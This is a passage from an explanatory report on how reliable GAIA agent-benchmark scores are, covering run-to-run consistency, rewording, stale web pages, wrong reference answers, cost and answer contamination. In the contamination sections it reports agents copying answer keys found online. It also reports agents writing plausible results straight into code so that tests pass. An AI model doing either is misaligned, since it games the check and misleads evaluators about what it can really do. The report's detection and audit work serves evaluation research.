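where p is the share of the five runs that got the question right. A question scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. Being wrong every time counts as perfectly consistent, so the measure says nothing about quality.

On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. The most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both have 0.84. If 20% of the questions were coin flips for an agent and the rest always went the same way, its consistency over five runs would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, because a coin-flip question averages 0.2. At 0.58, more than half of the questions would be coin flips.

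From this we can estimate how much reporting only the best run raises a score. With 33 coin-flip questions out of 165, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.9 questions, or 1.7 points. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or 2 points, above the mean. At a consistency of 0.58, the gain would be more than 3 points. On the 301 test questions, an agent with a consistency of 0.84 would gain four or five questions by submitting five times, which is more than the current record's lead. An agent that scores 93% probably varies less than that, since it has few questions left to get wrong.

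Rewording the questions had a larger effect. The team used GPT-4o to write five casual versions of each question, with typos and abbreviations. On these versions, the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their original accuracy, with a median of 82%. The most accurate agent kept 88%, falling from 79% to about 70%. Another agent kept 96%, falling from 73% to about 70%, which erased the first agent's 6-point lead.

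The rewording may cause some of that loss. One of the team's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "according to the most recent census data available". A casual version names France and Paris and asks for "recent census data", which removes two steps and makes the date less precise. GAIA questions often include a condition that rules out a second answer, so even slightly less precise wording can make the reference answer wrong for the new question.

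Tool faults seemed to matter much less, with 14 of the 15 agents keeping at least 95% of their accuracy and one keeping only 62%. But the test was gentle. The software made 20% of calls fail at first, then retried each of them up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The share of calls that failed for good was only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%.

The team also asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. The most accurate agent rated a correct answer above a wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About one in five of its answers would be wrong, and its ratings would barely help a user tell which.

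Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability on GAIA barely improved over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose. They tested only one harness, so agents might look more reliable on another. Princeton University's dashboard also has two pages, *Robustness on GAIA* and *Consistency on GAIA*, with different figures for 12 agents. These seem to come from an earlier round of tests, so mixing the two sets would be misleading.

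### Old web pages and wrong reference answers

GAIA's questions stay fixed while the web changes. One validation question asks for an island's population as Wikipedia gave it at the start of 2021. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* includes a transcript of an agent trying to answer it with a search tool and a page reader. The current article gave figures for 2022 and 2025, and more than 20 further searches didn't find the right one. The agent then asked the lead agent for access to old versions of the page, received a code tool, and found the figure in Wikipedia's revision history.

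An agent limited to search and current pages could have used up its whole budget on that question. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, but many sites don't. Scores from 2024 and late 2026 therefore come from somewhat different tests. Lost pages lower the later score and newer training data raises it, and the only way to separate the two effects is to rerun the old agent today.

Researchers must also choose whether to exclude questions with faulty reference answers. Suppose an agent gets 120 of the 165 validation questions right, including 6 of the 18 that anivenu's audit found unfixable. It scores 72.7% on the full set and 77.6% (114 of 147) without those 18. Both scores are valid, but one paper's score on the cleaned set can't be compared with another's on the full set.

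Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark can change its scores, as happened with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues scored their agents on all 50 tasks and on the 26 sound ones, all the agents were more accurate on the sound tasks. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because confident correct answers were no longer marked wrong. Their consistency did not reliably improve.

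Errors like these matter most at the top of a ranking. Strong agents solve nearly all the sound questions, so faulty questions make up a larger share of the ones they miss. When two systems both score around 93%, their order may depend on which one matches a wrong reference answer.

### What the remedies cost

A shared evaluation framework gives all its users the same questions, scoring and record-keeping. But Starace's study with Inspect showed that the framework's defaults, such as giving a browser only to the ReAct agent, also affect the results.

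*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Harbor, a framework that runs agents in isolated environments and uses adapters to translate benchmarks into its format. Testing every agent on every benchmark normally needs a separate integration for each pair, so 20 agents and 80 benchmarks would need 1,600. With Harbor, each agent and each benchmark needs only one integration, or 100 in total.

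The team checks each adapter against the original benchmark by running the same agent, model and settings on both versions several times and comparing the average scores and their standard errors. A bot, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer then inspect the code. Even so, when people later reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. In all four Gaia2 tasks in that review, the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the scorer required, so no agent could pass. A comparison of averages is unlikely to catch a few broken tasks among hundreds.

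Harbor's main experiment ran eight models on 6,627 tasks, three times in each of two harnesses. The roughly 318,000 task attempts cost more than $300,000, or about a dollar each. GAIA can cost much more per attempt with expensive models. TinyFish's *what a benchmark score actually contains* reports that a single GAIA evaluation can cost nearly $3,000 before caching discounts, so five repetitions would cost up to $15,000. Small research groups can't pay that for every model they test, which is one reason so many papers report a single run.

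Testing agents on a fixed collection of documents prevents changes to the web from affecting scores. Building the collection for BrowseComp-Plus took more than 400 hours of annotators' time, and the benchmark lost a third of its questions. For GAIA, the collection would also need old page versions, videos and street-level photographs, and the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent can cope with the real web. Skill with a fixed collection doesn't necessarily carry over to the real web. Of Yan and colleagues' three model copies, the one trained on a fixed collection did best on HotpotQA, at 48.0%, but far worse than the other two on GAIA.

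Publishing transcripts is cheaper, and it lets outsiders make paired comparisons, find crashed runs and check which answers a judge model accepted. Harbor's team released all of its transcripts, but GAIA's leaderboard doesn't require them. Openly publishing a GAIA transcript also puts the question and its answer on the web, where other agents can find them, which makes later scores less trustworthy.

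Reporting cost beside accuracy, as Kapoor and colleagues do in HAL, takes little extra work, but the dollar cost alone isn't enough. Shi and colleagues found that the strongest models used fewer tokens than weaker ones at every level of difficulty, but the weaker ones cost a half to a third as much per run. A paper should report both token use and dollar cost, with the date of the prices.

### What a GAIA score must state

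The table lists what a reader needs to know before comparing two GAIA scores, using a claim from October 2026 as an example. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* reports 78.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, ahead of seven other systems.

| What to state | The 78.2% claim |
|---|---|
| Question set and number of questions | All 165 validation questions, with their attached files |
| Scoring rule | Matching rule, then a language model for answers that fail it |
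| Attempts per question and number of runs | The level scores fit 46 of 53, 66 of 86 and 17 of 26, as a single run would give |
| Model and version in each role | Gemini 3 Flash for the lead agent and the subagents |
| Harness and tools | Public code and five named tools |
| Limits on steps, time or tokens | The lead agent sets each subagent's step budget and can extend it |
| Treatment of failed runs | A rival's 68.3% with another model fits 112 of 164, so one question seems to be missing |
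| Date of the runs | 2025 at the earliest, since a transcript shows a Wikipedia page with a 2025 figure |
| Uncertainty | ±6.3 points by the formula above; the results table gives none |
| Cost | Broken down by role for a version that uses DeepSeek-V3.2, with part of it estimated |

The claim covers the first two rows and its models and tools well, but readers have to work out the number of runs and the uncertainty themselves. It also can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's 93.36% because the questions differ and the judge has a fallback.

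In the paper, two of the system's three leads on GAIA are too small to distinguish from luck. With Gemini 3 Flash, it got 129 questions right and its closest rival 126, and no pattern of per-question results could make that gap statistically significant. The same is true of its four-question lead with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it led by 13 questions, 118 to 105, which is much harder to explain as chance. The paper's headline gain of 9.1% averages relative improvements over three models and three benchmarks, and most of it comes from Gaia2. On GAIA alone, the relative gains were about 12% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2% with Gemini 3 Flash.

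## Answers found online or remembered

An agent can match a GAIA reference answer without doing the work the question's author intended. In training contamination, the model remembers the answer because its training data included the question and answer. In search-time contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, usually because its search tool returns a copy of the benchmark or a page that quotes it. Answering from general knowledge doesn't count as contamination, although a closed-book test can't distinguish it from remembering a leaked answer.

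Search-time contamination leaves evidence because the page with the answer appears in the transcript, but training contamination may not. An agent that remembers "White; 5876" from training could still open the NASA page and a few biographies before answering, and its transcript would look as if it had worked out the answer.

### Why GAIA looked safe

Mialon and colleagues made resistance to memorization one of GAIA's four design principles. The answers did not appear in plain text on the web, so a model trained on web pages could not have read them there. The questions need many different sequences of steps, which rules out brute force. They also require a written answer, whereas a model with faulty reasoning can still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test. If models memorized the answers anyway, the team thought it would be easy to write new questions.

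Most of this only protects against answers that were on the web before GAIA came out. The team then published the validation questions with their answers, creating the kind of page its annotators had tried to avoid. The GAIA paper also prints the answers to its example questions, so a search for the wording of the acne trial question could well return the paper itself, which gives the answer as 90.

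The GAIA team predicted that the benchmark would decay partly through "catastrophic contamination of pre-training data", and suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year.

On the GAIA leaderboard page, the maintainers ask people not to train models on the validation set. They closed the validation leaderboard, explaining only that it was "no longer informative". They may have meant that answers had leaked, but the ranking would also have become uninformative if teams had tuned their agents on those questions. When answers are public, readers also can't tell whether a score came from a capable agent or a dishonest entry.

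### Agents that found the answer key

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the search-time problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A program flagged a question whenever the agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy of it. It flagged about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one run, the agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and switched to it.

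The flagged questions might just have been easier, so the team ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the full Humanity's Last Exam score is only

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points.

Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The leak rate therefore depends on the search tool as well as the benchmark.

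Kapoor and colleagues found similar behavior in HAL's transcripts. They searched 1,634 runs from three benchmarks with Docent, a program that uses language models to look for specified behaviors, and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. On AssistantBench, a set of multi-step web tasks, agents found the reference answer online in eight cases, in a Hugging Face copy of the dataset or a paper on the preprint site arXiv. Some agents also scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by searching. On two benchmarks that involve scientific code, agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

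The harness can also leak answers. The prompt of a published agent for τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped that agent from their results.

The eight AssistantBench cases are a minimum, because checking flagged runs by hand can rule out false flags but can't find leaks the program missed. The analysis did not cover GAIA's transcripts.

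### Three kinds of leak

A link to a dataset page doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer, and a search for Hugging Face links misses forums and exam sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three kinds of leak, each with its own detector:

- **Benchmark metadata.** The search returns links connected with the benchmark, such as a page with its name in the address. The detector compares every link with a list of patterns for dataset hosts, exam sites and benchmark names.
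- **Question context.** A page the agent opens contains the question's wording, or the article the question came from, without the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- **Explicit answer.** The page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and decides.

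On one question set, the explicit-answer detector found 83% of the leaks that human annotators had marked and had no false positives. On another set, people confirmed 95% of its flags.

The main tests ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on five medical question sets and 149 questions from the medical and scientific parts of Humanity's Last Exam. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often leaks occurred and the agent's accuracy.

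| Question set | Questions | Benchmark-related link returned | Answer found | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy where answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 87.3% | 94.9% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Medbullets5op | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 88.9% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, part | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
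| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 40.6% | 73.9% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, has the most leaks, probably because exam-preparation sites and forums have copied its questions for years, but newer sets have leaks too.

Only explicit answers reliably helped. On MedQA, the agent's tentative answer was right 8% of the time just before it opened a page with the answer and 90% of the time just after. Wang and colleagues also modelled the chance h(t) that the agent first reaches the right answer at turn t, given that it hasn't done so earlier:

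h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t)).

Here h₀(t) is the chance without any leak, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ each switch from 0 to 1 once the agent has met the corresponding kind of leak. An explicit answer multiplies the chance by exp(β₃), which ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six sets. The factor for benchmark metadata was below 1 on five of them, perhaps because agents tend to find dataset pages when they are already struggling.

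The study's main finding is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, a figure that comes from the Humanity's Last Exam questions. This seems too high for that set, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two percentage points. The 4% matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all the questions (24.8%) and on the 77 where no benchmark-related link came up (20.8%), but those two groups may not be equally hard.

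A simple formula gives a better idea of the effect:

inflation = L × (a − b),

where L is the share of questions with a leaked answer, a is the accuracy on them, and b is what the accuracy on those same questions would have been without the leak. On MedMCQA, L is 24.3% and a is 94.9%. If the agent would otherwise have done as well on them as on the remaining questions (about 85%), the inflation is about 2.5 points. If it would have done only as well as it did on the whole set with search turned off (72.5%), the inflation is more than 5 points. So 4% isn't a ceiling either.

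The formula also shows why a high leak rate can have little effect on accuracy. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have added more than two points.

The same mechanism applies to GAIA, but the percentages from medical exams don't. Medical exam questions have many more copies online than GAIA questions do. GAIA answers are easier to copy, though, because the questions have no answer options. Some medical sites listed the options in a different order, which misled the agent for a turn or two. Researchers can also turn search off to keep an agent from looking up medical exam answers, but about three-quarters of GAIA questions need the web.

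### Leaks on GAIA itself

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports the most direct evidence, from an audit of 803 stored runs on the validation set. The audited system is an AI business analyst sold by Leni, Dastidar's employer. A script searched the runs for links to the dataset, the GAIA paper and known copies in other projects, and found them in 25 runs (3.1%), covering 12 of the 165 questions. Nearly all were search results that the agent had not opened, though the extract shown with a result could still reveal an answer.

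Leni's system scored 75.2%, or 124 of 165, with one attempt per question. Seven of the runs behind that score contained a flagged link, and all seven gave the right answer. If the links had made no difference, all seven would be right about 14% of the time (0.752⁷), so this is only a weak hint that they helped. The score would drop to 70.9%, or 117 of 165, if the agent would otherwise have failed all seven, and to 74.1% if it would have done as well on them as on the other 158 questions. The leaks the script detected therefore added between about one and four points, or nothing if the agent never used them.

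Dastidar describes 70.9% as a conservative lower bound. The figure is conservative in how it treats the seven flagged runs, but the script detects only the sources on its list, and it misses remembered answers because they don't produce a link.

The same audit shows how benchmark questions can enter training data by accident. Leni trains small models partly on its users' activity, so a script compared 30,104 user messages with 365 benchmark questions. It flagged any message that shared a run of 13 words, or at least three runs of eight words, with a question. Four messages matched. They contained three questions, two of them from GAIA's validation set, which people had typed into the product during internal testing. Leni says it excludes internal accounts from training, but a company without that rule could easily train on its own tests.

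JoyAgent's 8-point drop from the validation set to the private test set could come from leaked validation answers or from tuning. Rabanser and colleagues' agents lost accuracy on reworded questions, but this is weak evidence of memorization, because a few typos probably wouldn't stop a model from recognizing a question it had memorized.

Starace suspects that memorization may explain part of the 84% to 85% that the best combinations of model and harness scored at Level 1. As an indirect check, Starace argues that if models mostly remembered the answers, scores would depend on the amount of training and not on the harness. Starace found that the harness mattered about as much at Level 1 as at Level 2, but for most of the models this finding holds only if the runs lost to the page-fetching fault count as wrong. Without those runs, the gap between harnesses was much smaller at Level 1 than at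 Level 2 for Opus and Gemini. Either remembered answers or easy questions would produce that pattern. Starace had planned to submit to the private test set, which would have been a better check, but did not.

The record on the private test set is well above the best validation score in HAL. The two scores come from very different systems, so comparing them can't measure leakage, but the record suggests that an agent can score above 90% without access to the official answers.

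A more informative test, also easy to run, would use the nine validation questions whose reference answers anivenu corrected. An agent that works out the answers itself should usually give the corrected ones and be marked wrong. An agent that keeps giving the official wrong answers has probably seen them, unless it tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. Nine questions are enough to detect heavy contamination, but not a few leaked answers.

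A more common test compares a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions about events after its training data ends. Researchers have often read a drop as a sign that the model had memorized the old ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that the drop depends heavily on how the questions are made. Scores on questions written by a language model and on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same material followed very different patterns over time. A gap between GAIA and a newer imitation of it, such as the 378 model-written variants in *Agent Behavior as Code*, would therefore be weak evidence of memorization.

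### Filters, blocklists and date limits

The simplest defence is to edit the agent's searches. In *MCP-Flow*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) removed the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from search queries when they tested agents on the text-only subset. This stops an agent from looking up the benchmark by name, but the agent can still find a copy by searching for a distinctive phrase from the question. The filter can also spoil a legitimate search, since Gaia is also the name of a European space telescope.

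Blocking websites is a stronger safeguard but an incomplete one. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face for all questions, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA dropped only modestly, and copies on other sites remained accessible. Hugging Face lets dataset owners require users to request access, but anyone who gets access can upload the data again without that restriction.

A blocklist can also remove pages that an agent needs. HAL's agents found some reference answers on arXiv, but Mialon and colleagues name arXiv as an example of a source that GAIA questions rely on. Blocking the whole site would make some questions much harder, so an evaluator has to find and block the individual papers that quote GAIA. Developers who use a provider's built-in search may not be able to do this. Han and colleagues ran their full set of experiments only on Perplexity's agents because the other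 providers offered too few search filters.

Another test limited searches to pages published before each benchmark came out. This lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, so newer pages must have helped, whether through leaks or by containing more information. For GAIA, the natural limit would be November 2023, because the annotators' sources existed by then and copies of the benchmark did not. But the filter relies on dates in the pages' metadata, so it might let through an undated copy of the benchmark and exclude a recently edited Wikipedia article.

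None of these measures affects what a model remembers from training.

### Private answers and repeated submissions

GAIA keeps its test answers private, so agents are less likely to find them online or remember them from training. This makes the test set the better basis for comparing systems. The questions are public, though, so anyone who posts a solution or an agent's transcript exposes the answer to later agents and models.

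Repeated submissions also leak some information, because each one returns a score. A team that submits two versions of its agent and keeps the better one has learned something about those 301 questions, even if it never sees an answer. The leaderboard reports a score for each level too, so the team can see at which levels a change helped.

Part of the resulting gain is luck, because only the best run is reported. Even an agent as consistent as the steadiest ones in Rabanser's tests would gain about seven questions by submitting 20 times. The rest of the gain comes from settings that suit these questions and may not suit others.

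The GAIA leaderboard page mentions no limit on submissions, though the software may enforce one. The record entry's name ends in "v22", which suggests many versions but doesn't show how many the company submitted. Publishing the number of submissions next to each score would help readers judge how much to trust a three-question lead. A stricter option would be to hold back some of the test questions and score each team on them only once.

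### Reading transcripts and writing new questions

Reviewing transcripts catches leaks that filters miss, and it can take little work when a script does the first pass. But it requires complete logs, which commercial research agents seldom provide and GAIA's leaderboard doesn't require. A reviewer must also decide whether the agent used a leaked answer or merely saw the link. Dastidar dealt with this by publishing the flags and the script, so that others can judge each case from the transcripts.

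Writing new questions would keep agents from finding or remembering the answers for a while. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question takes two hours of annotator time, so replacing the 165 validation questions would take 330 hours, or about $10,000 at $30 an hour. That is a third of what CustomGPT.ai spent on its record. Scores on the new questions would not be comparable with earlier ones, and agents could start finding the new answers online as soon as someone published them.

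Questions that are both new and hard take longer to prepare. For *LiveBrowseComp*, three people tried to solve each question, and the team kept it only if none solved it within 30 minutes. That check alone takes about 90 minutes of work per question. Three more people then checked the evidence, and a fourth compared their verdicts.

Generating questions automatically is cheaper but less accurate. *EvoBrowseComp*, built by Wang and colleagues after BrowseComp's answers had leaked into public data, uses AI agents to generate a fresh set of questions whenever the old one is no longer useful. When people checked a sample of 400 questions, 87.8% had correct evidence, a clear question that fit the evidence, and an answer that followed from it. At that rate, a new set of 165 questions would contain about 20 faulty ones, not many fewer than the 27 that anivenu found in GAIA's validation set.
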